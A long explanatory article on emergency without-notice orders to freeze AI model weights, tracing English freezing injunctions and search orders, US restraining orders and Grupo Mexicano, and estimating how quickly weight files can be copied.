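# Emergency Court and Government Orders to Freeze AI Model Weights

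## What model weights are and what a without-notice order does

An emergency order to freeze AI model weights, issued by a court or government agency, forbids the holder of a trained AI model from moving, copying, selling or destroying the files that contain it. The order is unlikely to work unless it comes without notice, meaning that the judge or official hears only the side requesting it and the holder first learns of it when it arrives. Lawyers call such an order *ex parte*, "from one side". Courts have made these orders for decades against bank accounts and business records, and more recently against cryptocurrency. AI models are a newer target. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to cut foreign nationals off from two of its newest models, and lawmakers have since proposed emergency powers of their own.

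### What the files hold and where they sit

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers it uses to predict text. Software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Training is the slow and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. When it ends, the developer has the weights as ordinary files on disk.

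Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes weights as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. The largest models now have trillions. The only other part is the architecture, which specifies which multiplications happen in what order and fits in a comparatively short program. A footnote to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the two together are "the entire, functioning model".

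A copy of the weight files is identical to the original, so it works exactly as well. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the holder may not notice. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download, show how little else a newcomer needs to offer a model. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot chose to publish K3, but a stolen copy of a model would run just as well, which is why RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from an American research institute, lists replication of the model among the consequences of theft.

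The remaining obstacle is hardware, but the requirements are lower than one might expect. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion weights. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than a hobbyist's desktop can provide, but a small company could easily obtain it.

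Developers who keep their weights private still store them in several places. The cluster that trained the model holds the final files and usually a series of earlier snapshots, some nearly as capable as the final model. The machines that answer users' questions need the weights in memory, so a popular model exists in many complete copies at once. Backups add more copies. Developers rent much of this hardware from cloud companies. Amazon, as Rozenshtein notes, is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing. Users never hold the weights, because they only send a prompt over the internet and get text back.

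### How long a copy takes

The size of the files depends on how many weights the model has and how many bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes about two and a quarter hours.

Real models vary around that figure, partly because developers can store each weight with more or less precision. Sixteen bits, or two bytes, is a common choice; rounding to four bits makes the files a quarter of the size but loses some quality. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but its files total 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for anyone to deploy in November.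 The successor has the same number of weights, and 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) put its size at about 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at four.

| Files | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, four-bit | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
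| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, sixteen-bit | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 12 hours 27 minutes |

These times optimistically assume a connection running at full speed with no other traffic, and a careful holder may have deliberately capped outgoing traffic. But someone in a hurry can split the files across several connections or carry them out of the building on a drive. The figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude, which is enough for the legal argument.

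### From application to return date

*The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025) rewrote the procedure in England and Wales for seeking an interim injunction, a court order that holds until trial or some earlier date. A party who wants such an order must ordinarily serve the papers on the other side at least three days before the hearing. In three days, a 1-gigabit line could transfer 32 copies of the trillion-weight model.

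A claimant who believes that a company is about to send a model's weights somewhere they can't be recovered can apply for an order without notice. The claimant files an application, the evidence and a draft of the order, if possible two hours before the hearing. If the matter is too urgent for that, the judge can hear it first and receive the formal papers the same day or the next working day. The claimant can apply before starting a lawsuit if the matter is urgent or the interests of justice call for an early order. Even when applying without notice, the claimant must take steps to tell the company, unless there is reason to believe that secrecy is essential.

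The court hears only the claimant's evidence at this stage, and the safeguards are meant to make up for that. The claimant must set out all relevant facts and explain why the company has had no notice. Evidence for a freezing injunction, which stops a defendant from putting assets beyond the reach of a judgment, must be given by affidavit or affirmation. Judges also impose a duty of full and frank disclosure, which requires a party heard alone to tell the court the facts and arguments that would help the absent side. The claimant's team takes a note of the hearing because the company will later be entitled to read what the judge heard.

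If the judge agrees, the order must specify what the company must do or not do. It usually also contains an undertaking in damages, the claimant's promise to pay for any loss the order causes if it turns out the judge should not have made it. The order sets a return date, an early hearing at which the company can appear.

The claimant then serves the order on the company as soon as practicable, along with the application, the evidence and the note of the hearing. Often the more important recipient is an intermediary, a third party able to carry out the order or defeat it. When a court freezes money, the intermediary is the bank, and for weights it might be the cloud company whose disks hold the files. Any third party affected by the order who was not at the hearing can ask for the material given to the judge.

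On the return date, the judge hears both sides for the first time and then continues, changes or discharges the order. If the judge discharges it, the respondent can make a claim on the undertaking.

American federal courts do much the same with the temporary restraining order, a short order that keeps things as they are until a hearing. According to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a judge may grant one without notice only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. The applicant must also give security, normally a sum of money or a bond. The rule's text in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires the court to hold the full hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost all other business, and lets the restrained party ask the court to end the order on two days' notice or less. If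 the applicant does not pursue the case at the hearing, the court must dissolve the order.

### Why notice matters, and what its absence costs

In *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd*, Lord Hoffmann (2009) gave probably the clearest account of when a judge should hear only one side. Writing for the Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, he allowed this only if notice would let the defendant take steps to defeat the order, or if there is literally no time to give any. He expected cases of pure urgency to be rare because an applicant can nearly always make a telephone call, and he considered any notice "better than none."

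Even notice by telephone could give a holder time to copy the weights. Copying takes thirteen minutes, about as long as it takes to call a company's lawyer and for the lawyer to call the client. But this shows only that a holder could move the files. A large company with staff, contracts and offices in the country has a lot to lose by defying a court that it knows is about to act, so a claimant who wants secrecy should have some reason to think this particular holder would do it. Without that requirement, a claimant could justify a secret hearing against anyone who owns a computer file.

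*Olint* shows what a judge can miss when only one side is heard. The company provided services to an investment club that the press suspected of being a Ponzi scheme, and its bank gave notice that it would close the company's accounts on 14 January 2008. Three days before that date, the company obtained an injunction to stop the closure without notifying the bank. The judge heard both sides in March and refused in April to continue the injunction. An appeal court granted a new one in July, and the Privy Council overturned it the following January, more than a year after the first application. By then the company's case had failed. One of its claims, for example, depended on the bank dominating the Jamaican market, but the bank was the second-largest of six and had no more than 37 per cent of lending.

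Hoffmann also learned that applications without notice had become common practice in Jamaica. In another case, a customer had known for eleven weeks that its bank account would close, but applied to the court without the bank present on the day it was due to close. The injunction lasted a month, until a judge heard the bank. Such an order can be worth having even when the underlying claim is weak, because it lasts until the other side is heard. American judges have long had the same concern. Lumbard (1958), in *Arvida Corporation v. Honorable Sidney Sugarman*, reminded trial courts that the federal rule exists to give people "a chance to be heard before the drastic order of restraint issues".

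Hoffmann held that a judge with only half the evidence should take whichever course seems likely to cause the least irremediable prejudice, meaning harm that money cannot later put right. Weights are an unusually one-sided case under this test, because nobody can reliably recover a copy once it is out, whereas stopping the holder from moving its files for a week, while still letting it use them, does comparatively little harm. If the order also takes the model away from its users, a judge would want more confidence in the claimant's case, because lost business and stranded customers are harder to put right.

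### Freeze, seizure, shutdown and preservation

So it matters which order one has in mind, and public debate tends to run four of them together.

A freeze leaves the files with their holder but forbids moving, copying, selling or destroying them. The model can keep answering questions. But starting a model requires copying its weights from disk into the chips' memory, so a flat ban on copying would stop the holder from restarting a crashed server. A sensible freeze has to permit this copying while forbidding any other kind.

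A seizure puts property into the custody of officials or a court. This works well for a painting, but seizing one set of disks that hold model weights achieves very little if backups remain, so a seizure of weights also needs a freeze or deletion order.

A preservation order keeps data intact for later examination, but it may do nothing to prevent copying. It can even create more copies, since one way to preserve data is to duplicate it. English courts, for example, can make an imaging order, under which an independent expert copies the contents of a party's storage devices or online accounts. This is fairly harmless for emails, but an extra copy of a dangerous model's weights also has to be guarded.

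A shutdown order stops the holder from running the model or serving it to users. It is the order most easily mistaken for a freeze, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying or moving the weights. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to stop serving a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Within ten minutes, every user gets an error message, but the files are still on the storage servers. An engineer with the right access could then send them to another company over a 10-gigabit line in under 20 minutes without breaching the order.

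The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked in practice as a shutdown, because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and turned both models off for everyone. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department's letter also covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States. But an export restriction does not obviously apply to a transfer between two American companies.

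English judges already have much of the power a regulator would want. They can act within hours, before any lawsuit exists, and their list of interim remedies expressly allows for others. But they normally require the applicant to have a legal right that it will go on to assert at trial, and a public body that merely fears what a model might do may not have one. A statute could supply the right to sue. It could also let an agency issue the order itself, with a judge reviewing it afterwards or not at all. The question is whether courts and existing statutes are fast and broad enough to freeze a set of weights, or whether legislators have to grant the power before an emergency.

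## Freezing injunctions in English law since Mareva

Until May 1975, English judges believed they had no power to freeze a defendant's money before trial. They followed *Lister v Stubbs*, an 1890 Court of Appeal decision about a foreman who took secret commissions from one of his employer's suppliers and invested the proceeds. The employer asked the court to stop him from selling the investments before trial. The court refused because the employer had not yet proved that the foreman owed it anything, and a person who merely claims a debt has no right to security for it.

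This rule protected defendants from weak claims, but it also allowed a foreign company to run up a debt, empty its London bank account and leave the creditor with a judgment it could not collect. *The Big Freeze* (Foxton, 2024), a talk by a Commercial Court judge, describes how the rule changed. On 20 May 1975, in *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v Karageorgis*, a shipping company asked Mr Justice Donaldson, without notice to the debtor, to stop the debtor from moving money out of London banks. Donaldson refused. Two days later the Court of Appeal granted the order in a short judgment, after a hearing in which nobody mentioned *Lister v Stubbs*.

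The next month, the owners of a ship called the *Mareva* made a similar request to Donaldson, who thought that *Lister* ruled it out but granted a brief order so that they could appeal. The Court of Appeal sided with the shipowners and gave fuller reasons. Lord Denning, who presided over both appeals, relied on a statute that let judges grant an injunction whenever it was just or convenient. He later called the new order "the greatest piece of judicial law reform in my time". Lawyers called it a Mareva injunction until procedural reforms in the late 1990s renamed it a freezing injunction.

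Claimants soon applied for Mareva injunctions often. In 1979, Mr Justice Mustill said there were about 20 applications a month and that judges granted almost all of them. In 1986, Mr Justice Bingham complained of hundreds a year, with relatively few refused. Twenty a month is already 240 a year, so the two figures do not necessarily show growth. Nobody seems to have counted since, and Popplewell (2025), an appeal judge, found no current statistics for his lecture *The Mareva at 50*. The old figures also cover only the first hearing, which the defendant does not attend, so they can't show how many of the orders were justified.

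### What the claimant must show

The modern test comes from the Privy Council's 2021 decision in *Broad Idea*, and Lord Justice Males set it out in the Court of Appeal's *MEX Group Worldwide Limited v Stewart Owen Ford & Ors* (2024). The claimant needs a good arguable case that a court will order someone to pay it money. Mustill defined that phrase in 1983 as a case "more than barely capable of serious argument", though not necessarily one with a better than even chance of success. Both sides can have a good arguable case. The claimant need not have sued yet, and the judgment it seeks can come from a foreign court.

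The defendant must also have assets against which the claimant could enforce that judgment. The order usually covers those assets only up to the value of the claim. In *Tripwire South LLC v Astor International Limited & Ors*, for example, the limit was $25 million, and a defendant with more than that was free to use the rest.

There must also be a real risk that the defendant will deal with its assets in a way that leaves the judgment unpaid. Lawyers call this the risk of dissipation, and it covers moving assets, hiding them or reducing their value. The claimant must prove the risk with solid evidence, separately for each defendant. The dissipation must also be unjustified. A company can go on paying its suppliers, and a family can go on using an offshore trust that it set up for tax reasons, even if this leaves less for the claimant to collect. An arguable case of dishonesty is not automatically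 enough, but a judge may need little more if the dishonesty bears on what the defendant might do with its assets. The claimant need not show that the defendant intends to avoid paying, because the test is the likely effect of the defendant's actions.

Finally, the judge must consider whether the order would be just and convenient in all the circumstances. This is the only requirement in the statute, now section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981. But Popplewell reports that once a claimant has shown a good arguable case and a risk of dissipation, judges usually grant the order without considering this point separately.

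### Why banks obey

A freezing injunction binds a person and gives the claimant no ownership of the frozen assets. The claimant also gets no priority over other creditors if the defendant goes bankrupt. A defendant who disobeys the order is in contempt of court and can go to prison, even if they did not mean to breach it.

That threat may not deter someone who is already planning to leave the country, so claimants rely mainly on the defendant's bank. The bank is not a party to the case, but once it receives the order it must obey, because anyone who knows about an injunction and helps to break it is also in contempt. Popplewell traces this rule to an 1897 case in which Edwin Murray spent a month in prison for staging a boxing contest at 53 Fetter Lane, knowing that a court had forbidden the tenant to hold one there. But in *Customs and Excise Commissioners v Barclays Bank* (2006), the House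 of Lords decided that a bank which carelessly lets frozen money leave an account does not have to compensate the claimant.

Since the late 1980s, English judges have also frozen assets abroad. An English court can't realistically punish a bank in Singapore for following Singaporean law, and the courts there would object if it tried. The standard worldwide order therefore does not bind third parties abroad until a local court makes it enforceable. It can bind a bank with offices in London, but the bank's foreign branches can still do what they reasonably believe local law or their contract with the customer requires. The claimant also promises not to enforce the order in another country without the English court's permission.

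The claimant needs to know which banks to notify, so the order requires the defendant to disclose its assets within days or even hours. The disclosure often has to cover everything worth more than £5,000 anywhere in the world.

### The safeguards

To meet the duty of full and frank disclosure, the claimant must make proper enquiries before applying and tell the court about any defence it can reasonably expect. Burying an unfavourable document in a large bundle does not satisfy the duty. If the claimant breaches the duty, the court will usually discharge the order, even if it would have granted the order had it known all the facts. The penalty is deliberately harsh, to deter future claimants as well. The court can still keep the order in place where justice requires it and punish the breach in another way, such as with a costs order.

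A judge cannot force a claimant to give an undertaking in damages, but a private claimant who refuses will not normally get the order. Regulators are often exempt. The undertaking is worth little if the claimant has no money, so the defendant can ask for fortification, meaning a payment into court or some other security. In a 2024 case described by the Solicitors Journal, a claimant said it could not afford fortification because of the wrong it was suing over. The judge, Foxton, ordered it to disclose its own assets, up to a value of $1 million.

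The court has not yet decided the claim, and the defendant did not know about the hearing, so the order allows it to spend money on living expenses, legal advice and ordinary business. Without the allowance for legal advice, a claimant could win by leaving the defendant unable to pay for a defence. The standard order also lets the defendant end the freeze by paying the amount of the claim into court or providing other security. The claimant is then protected and has no further reason to control the defendant's property.

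On the return date, the claimant must prove its case afresh. The Court of Appeal held in *Mex* that the claimant gets no credit for having persuaded a judge at the first hearing.

### Two orders that failed

In April 2018, Angola's sovereign wealth fund obtained a worldwide order freezing up to $3 billion. The order covered 20 people and companies (Pinsent Masons, *Freezing injunction duty of disclosure 'should not be taken lightly'*). The fund had placed about $5 billion under the management of Quantum Global, a group owned almost entirely by Jean-Claude Bastos. The fund alleged that Bastos and its former chairman, José Filomeno dos Santos, had misappropriated the money, partly through $406 million in fees (Browne, Price and Schurr, 2018, *English High Court Confirms the Strict Duty of Full and Frank Disclosure*).

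The defendants got their hearing in late July, about three months after the order, before Popplewell, then a High Court judge, who discharged the order. He found eight breaches of the duty of disclosure and said that a fair account "would have put a very different complexion on the application". He could understand the occasional slip in a case of this size, but these breaches concerned matters central to the allegation of dishonesty. He also found no solid evidence that the defendants would dissipate their assets, though he would have discharged the order even with such evidence. The court also had no jurisdiction over most of the underlying claims, according to Mondaq's *Fundo Soberano de Angola v Dos Santos*. Popplewell did not find that the fund's lawyers had deliberately misled the court, but he thought the position was "less clear" for the fund's staff, as Capital Markets in Africa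 reported.

*Mex* is more troubling because the claimant turned out to have a case. Mex Group, a Hong Kong holding company, was suing in Scotland over an alleged conspiracy to undo a settlement that had paid it €36 million. In October 2023, Mr Justice Lavender in London granted it a worldwide freezing order to support the Scottish claim. That December, a deputy judge set the order aside against the three defendants who had challenged it: Michael Gollits, a German investment manager; his firm; and a fund manager in Luxembourg.

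Lavender had received 1,322 pages of documents, but they left out some of the most important facts. A judge in the British Virgin Islands had found a good arguable case that the settlement was itself a fraud. Mex's affidavit mentioned the judge's criticisms and said that an appeal court had removed him for apparent bias. It did not mention that the appeal court had upheld his finding in a second judgment on the same day. Mex's barrister, apparently unaware of this, told Lavender that the appeal court had reversed the findings. Lord Justice Coulson drew a strong inference that whoever prepared the evidence had deliberately left out the second judgment.

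Lavender also asked why Mex had not applied sooner. The question was sensible because a claimant who waits for a year is probably not very worried that the money will disappear. Mex answered that it had hired its investigators in August 2023. In fact they had been producing reports since at least March 2022, and by August 2022 Mex had almost all the information it later relied on. Mex also told him that Gollits and his firm were not parties to the British Virgin Islands litigation, when Mex had itself made them parties and so could have asked for a freeze there. Mex did not disclose either that in 2022 it had signed a document transferring its claims to another company, which raised the question of whether it still had any claims to bring.

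By the time the Court of Appeal heard the case in July 2024, a search order in Scotland had produced documents that supported Mex. The judges accepted that Mex had a good arguable case and that there was a risk of dissipation, but they dismissed its appeal. None of the three defendants had assets or a presence in England, so an English court should not have frozen their assets worldwide, and the failures of disclosure were serious enough on their own to end the order. Coulson held that the new documents could not save it, because claimants would then have a reason to keep defending badly obtained orders in the hope that supporting evidence would emerge.

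But the freeze lasted throughout the appeal, because the courts had suspended the decision to set it aside. Gollits spent more than nine months under the order, although the courts ruled against it both times he was able to answer it. The return date exposed the problem in both cases, but only because the defendants could pay specialist lawyers for several days of argument. A large AI company could probably do the same, but a start-up whose main asset was the frozen model might not be able to.

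### The remedy at fifty

Some lawyers think the answer is to demand a stronger claim at the outset. In 2019, an appeal judge seemed to suggest that a claimant should have the better of the argument, which is roughly the test for bringing a foreign defendant before an English court. High Court judges then disagreed about whether the law had changed. In *Isabel dos Santos v Unitel S.A* (2024), a case against another child of Angola's former president, the Court of Appeal rejected the stricter test. A victim of fraud may be unable to show it has the better argument before seeing the other side's documents, and judges can't hold a miniature trial every time someone needs an urgent order.

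Popplewell, by now an appeal judge, went further, and his two colleagues agreed. He held that "good arguable case" means no more than a serious issue to be tried, the usual threshold for interim injunctions. He reasoned that a claim strong enough to go to trial may deserve protection, and that judges can allow for the harshness of a freeze when they consider the other parts of the test. 4 Stone Buildings' *Judgment handed down in Dos Santos v Unitel SA [2024] EWCA Civ 1109* (2024), a note from the chambers of one of the losing side's barristers, called this "a radical shift in the law". Foxton pointed out that judges already require a stronger case for some other drastic orders, such as those that stop a party from suing abroad. The Solicitors Journal raises a further difficulty based on *Evans v Barclays* (2025), where the Supreme Court observed that a claim can survive an attempt to dismiss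 it without trial and still appear very weak. If the threshold for a freeze is the same, a very weak claim could support one.

The test is stricter in most Canadian provinces, which require a strong prima facie case, and in New York, which requires a claim that is more likely than not to succeed. In Popplewell's experience, the choice between the two English phrases would rarely have changed the result. A threshold would have to be considerably higher than either to restrain claimants much.

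Popplewell is more worried about what happens after the defendant receives the order. In a show of hands at a June 2025 seminar, the general view among judges and lawyers was that courts granted the remedy too readily and that it often treated defendants unfairly. Popplewell singles out the disclosure of assets. The defendant has to find a lawyer, understand the order and list its property, usually before it can challenge anything. The claimant keeps the information even if the order is later discharged, and some claimants use every discrepancy to threaten contempt proceedings. He suggests, among other things, that an independent solicitor could receive the list instead and notify the banks. He stops short of recommending reforms but raises the possibility of a comprehensive review.

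### The American refusal

American federal judges cannot freeze a defendant's assets to protect an ordinary claim for money. The Supreme Court decided this 5–4 in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). Grupo Mexicano, a struggling builder of toll roads, had missed a payment on notes held by American investment funds. It was planning to transfer its most valuable remaining assets to other creditors, and a judge in New York ordered it not to.

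Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that the federal courts, which Congress created in 1789, have only the powers that the English Court of Chancery had that year. At that time, a creditor needed a judgment before a court would interfere with a debtor's property, and the English courts kept to that rule until 1975. He also worried that if the first creditor to reach a judge could tie up a company's assets, every creditor would race to court, and a business that might have recovered would fail. He thought Congress was better placed to decide whether the order was worth that risk. It did not help the funds that English judges called the order one of the law's two "nuclear weapons", a nickname from Donaldson, the judge who had refused the first application in 1975.

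Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that courts of equity were supposed to adapt to new conditions, as the English courts had done. Debtors could now send assets abroad almost instantly, and she saw no reason to deny judges a remedy that they could confine to strong cases with a real threat of loss. Her point about speed applies even more strongly to computer files. The majority's rule does not bar a freeze when the claimant has a right to the particular property in dispute, and Congress can authorise a freeze by statute, as it has for unpaid taxes.

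### Applying the test to model weights

A regulator would struggle to meet the first element of the English test. If an agency believed a developer was about to send a dangerous model to a buyer abroad, a freezing injunction would have no future judgment to protect, because the developer would owe the agency no money. A rival whose weights the developer had stolen would be in a better position, but it would seek an ordinary interim injunction based on its rights in the stolen files.

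A creditor could try to use a freezing injunction to stop a developer from publishing its model weights. Weights may be the most valuable thing an AI company has, and publishing them could destroy much of their value. *Broad Idea* treats such a loss of value as a form of dissipation. But the order would protect only the debt, so the developer could pay the amount into court and then publish the model. A company that regularly releases open weights could also argue that publication was part of its ordinary business.

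Even if a judge ignored the missing debt, the applicant would need solid evidence that the developer was likely to move the files. In another 2024 case reported by the Solicitors Journal, the judge distinguished evidence of dissipation from evidence that a defendant merely had the means, opportunity and motive. A message arranging a transfer would therefore be much better evidence than a fast internet connection, which shows only that the developer has the means to move the files. The applicant would also have to tell the judge about the developer's security measures, any innocent reason for moving the files and how long the applicant had known about the danger. After *Mex*, the applicant would normally need some connection between the developer and England.

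An English judge might still grant an order freezing model weights. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that judges can grant injunctions against unidentified future trespassers, and the statute's wording is as broad as it was when Denning relied on it. But the applicant would be asking for new law in an emergency, and the first judge might refuse. Nippon Yusen Kaisha waited two days between Donaldson's refusal and its successful appeal, and a model can be copied in far less time than that.

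## Civil search orders and the abuses that reformed them

A freezing injunction protects money but does little to stop someone from destroying evidence. In December 1975, about six months after approving the first freezing orders, the Court of Appeal approved another kind of order made without notice, which requires a defendant to let the other side in to search. Lawyers called it an Anton Piller order, after the company that won it, and now call it a search order. It is relevant to model weights because it sends people to where the evidence is.

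### An order to give permission

Anton Piller, a German maker of electric motors and generators, had designed a frequency converter for IBM's computers. The company's British agent, Manufacturing Processes, had Piller's manuals and drawings. In October 1975, two of the agent's managers told Piller that their employer was secretly helping a rival manufacturer copy Piller's machines. They had documents to support this, including a telex in which the rival looked forward to a prototype with exactly the same features as Piller's. Piller wanted an injunction but feared the agent would destroy the papers or send them abroad once it heard about the case.

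Mr Justice Brightman granted the injunction but refused to order a search. He thought such orders could become "an instrument of oppression" if a rich company used them against a small one when the judge had heard only the rich company's side. Piller appealed. According to the Court of Appeal's *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd & Ors* (1975), Lord Denning and two colleagues heard the appeal in private, made the order and gave their reasons publicly six days later.

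Denning accepted that no English court could issue a warrant to search a house for incriminating papers. Judges had settled this in *Entick v Carrington* in 1765, and he did not want to weaken the rule. He distinguished the new order from a warrant because it required the defendant to permit entry but gave the claimant no authority to enter without that permission, whether by breaking down a door or walking through an open one. If the defendant refused, the claimant's team had to accept the refusal and report it to the court.

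A defendant who refuses entry disobeys a judge and is in contempt of court. The trial judge may also infer that the defendant had something to hide. Denning expected that the defendant's solicitor would often advise allowing entry. According to York University's *Anton Piller Orders and Privileged Documents* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised that these orders resemble private search warrants, and that the threat of contempt makes it hard for ordinary citizens to tell the two apart.

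Lord Justice Ormrod set three conditions for a search order. The claimant needs an extremely strong prima facie case, meaning one that looks very likely to succeed on the evidence so far. The actual or potential damage to the claimant must be very serious. There must be clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating documents or things, and a real possibility that the defendant will destroy them before both sides can be heard. These conditions are much more demanding than the "good arguable case" that supports a freezing injunction.

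The agent let Piller's team in, but one of the agent's directors was abroad with one of the most important files. When Piller eventually saw the file, Piller's barrister, Hugh Laddie, was not satisfied that it was intact. Denning still considered the order a success.

### The raids of the 1980s

Search orders soon became common, especially against people selling pirated films and music. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *TBD v Simons* (2020) traces their history and singles out three notorious cases.

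In *Columbia Picture Industries v Robinson* (1987), film companies obtained a search order and a freezing injunction against a video pirate who also ran a lawful business. Their solicitors had not made proper disclosure to the judge. During the search, they took material the order did not cover, then wrongly kept some of it and lost some. The two orders shut down Robinson's business, and Mr Justice Scott found that the film companies had intended this. He awarded the defendants £10,000 in damages despite the piracy. Scott thought judges had been granting such orders too readily. He also rejected the practice of persuading defendants to "consent" to the removal of extra material, unless their own solicitor was there to confirm that they had agreed freely.

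In *Lock International v Beswick* (1989), a metal detector manufacturer suspected former employees of taking its secrets to a competitor. A court order let it search the competitor's premises and three of the employees' homes, and gave its staff immediate access to the competitor's confidential documents and prototypes. Mr Justice Hoffmann, who later wrote the *Olint* judgment, set the order aside for non-disclosure and said that no judge should have granted it. He reasoned that someone who takes a customer list will not necessarily destroy it in defiance of a court, so an order to hand over or preserve the documents is often enough. Even with a dishonest defendant, the claimant's solicitors could have copied the papers and kept them from their client until a hearing.

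In *Universal Thermosensors v Hibben* (1992), former employees had dishonestly taken customer lists and pricing information and set up a rival business. The search recovered documents that might otherwise never have been found, but the claimant's team carried it out badly. They arrived at one home at 7.15 in the morning, where a woman was alone with her children. The claimant's managing director was able to go through all of a competitor's documents. During the trial, the defendants settled a claim against the claimant's solicitors, and three defendants received £10,000 each. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, thought the case showed both the virtues and the vices of the procedure.

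A challenge under the European Convention on Human Rights had failed three years earlier. In February 1981, film companies obtained a search order against Anthony Chappell, who ran a video-cassette club. Police with a warrant to look for obscene videos searched his premises at the same time as the claimants. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints for the court, allowed only his complaint about how the claimants had served the order and carried out their search. In *Case of Chappell v. the United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8, which protects private life and the home.

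The court accepted that a search order could be "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires, even though it was based on judges' decisions, because the published cases made the rules sufficiently clear. The search also had a legitimate aim, the protection of copyright. The remaining question was whether it was proportionate. The order limited when the search could take place, how many people could carry it out and how they could use what they found, and the claimants had given an undertaking in damages. The court criticised the simultaneous police search, which made it harder for Chappell to follow what was happening, but did not think the defects were serious enough to make the search disproportionate. A government defending a power to search for weights could therefore cite *Chappell*, but the order would need to contain similar limits.

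### What the reforms changed

Nicholls took his main remedy from a 1990 article by Martin Dockray and Laddie, the barrister who had done most to create the order. They proposed that an experienced solicitor from outside the claimant's firm should serve the order, supervise the search and report to the court, at the claimant's expense. In 1994, the senior judges included this supervising solicitor in a standard form of order.

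Parliament followed with section 7 of the Civil Procedure Act 1997. Until then, the orders had rested largely on the courts' inherent powers. Section 7 lets the High Court order someone to permit a search of premises in England and Wales, to preserve evidence or property at issue in existing or proposed proceedings. The searchers can make copies and, if the order allows, hold items for safekeeping. Section 7 also preserves a person's right to refuse to do something that might incriminate them. Parliament had already removed that right in intellectual-property cases, and instead barred the use of the resulting information in a prosecution.

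The current rules, in force since April 2025, require claimants to start from a model order and point out to the judge any changes they make. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* require the supporting affidavit to explain how likely the material is to disappear without the order and to describe the supervising solicitor's experience.

Many terms in the Ministry of Justice's *Model for a Search and Imaging Order* (2025) address complaints made in the 1980s. The supervising solicitor should normally serve the order on a weekday, no earlier than 9.30 am, so that the defendant can reach a lawyer, and must explain it in everyday language. The defendant can then delay the search for up to two hours to take legal advice, and has a similar period to gather documents that may be privileged, such as confidential correspondence with a lawyer. People who could profit from what they see should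 not attend unless their presence is essential. If someone at the premises is likely to be alone, the judge must consider sending a suitable companion with the supervising solicitor.

Before the claimant's solicitors can remove an item covered by the order, they must list it and give the defendant a reasonable chance to check the list. They must normally return original documents within two working days, unless the documents belong to the claimant. The supervising solicitor reports to the judge and both sides, typically within 48 hours of the search. The search team can't carry out the order at the same time as a police search warrant, so the double search Chappell experienced should not happen again.

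### Copying the computer

These safeguards are designed for an intrusion that happens on the day of the search. But when a computer is searched, much of the intrusion can happen months later, when someone reads the copy, or image, that an expert made of it.

The Canadian courts faced this problem in *Celanese Canada v Murray Demolition* (2006). Law Times' *SCC removes counsel from espionage case* explains that Celanese had accused Canadian Bearings and others of stealing technology during the demolition of its chemical plant in Edmonton. Celanese obtained a search order, and its lawyers seized electronic documents. The order required them to list everything they took, but Leger Robic Richard (2007), a Canadian law firm, pointed out that a computer can hold far more files than lawyers have time to examine during a search. Some of the seized files turned out to be privileged, and Celanese's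 lawyers had already reviewed part of the material.

The Supreme Court of Canada removed the law firm from the case, blaming "carelessness and an excessively adversarial approach" (quoted in Excess Copyright, *Excess in Anton Piller Orders*, 2006). The court also required the searching side to show that no harm would result from what its lawyers had seen. This was sensible because the defendants could hardly know what the lawyers had read or remembered.

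*TBD v Simons* went wrong in a similar way, even though an English supervising solicitor was present. TBD, which made baggage trolleys and aircraft steps, believed that its former employee Andrew Simons had taken designs to a competitor, G2A. In November 2018, TBD's team searched G2A's premises and imaged Simons's phone, a portable drive, three computers, a server and several email accounts. The search helped TBD. Within a week, Simons handed over nine files of documents and admitted that he had lied in an earlier affidavit.

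On the day of the search, the two sides had agreed not to inspect the images until they or a judge settled how to search them. TBD's solicitors, Acuity, later proposed 96 keywords, including "quote", "order" and "manual", and lists of names that they kept secret. Simons, who by then had no lawyer, objected that the keywords would expose his private life and other companies' secrets. Acuity went ahead without asking the judge to decide. The keywords matched about 146,000 of 400,000 documents, and Acuity also received access to complete copies of the images. It used the material to threaten another director with contempt proceedings and to question Ryanair about its order with G2A. TBD's claim form had valued the case at no more than £100,000.

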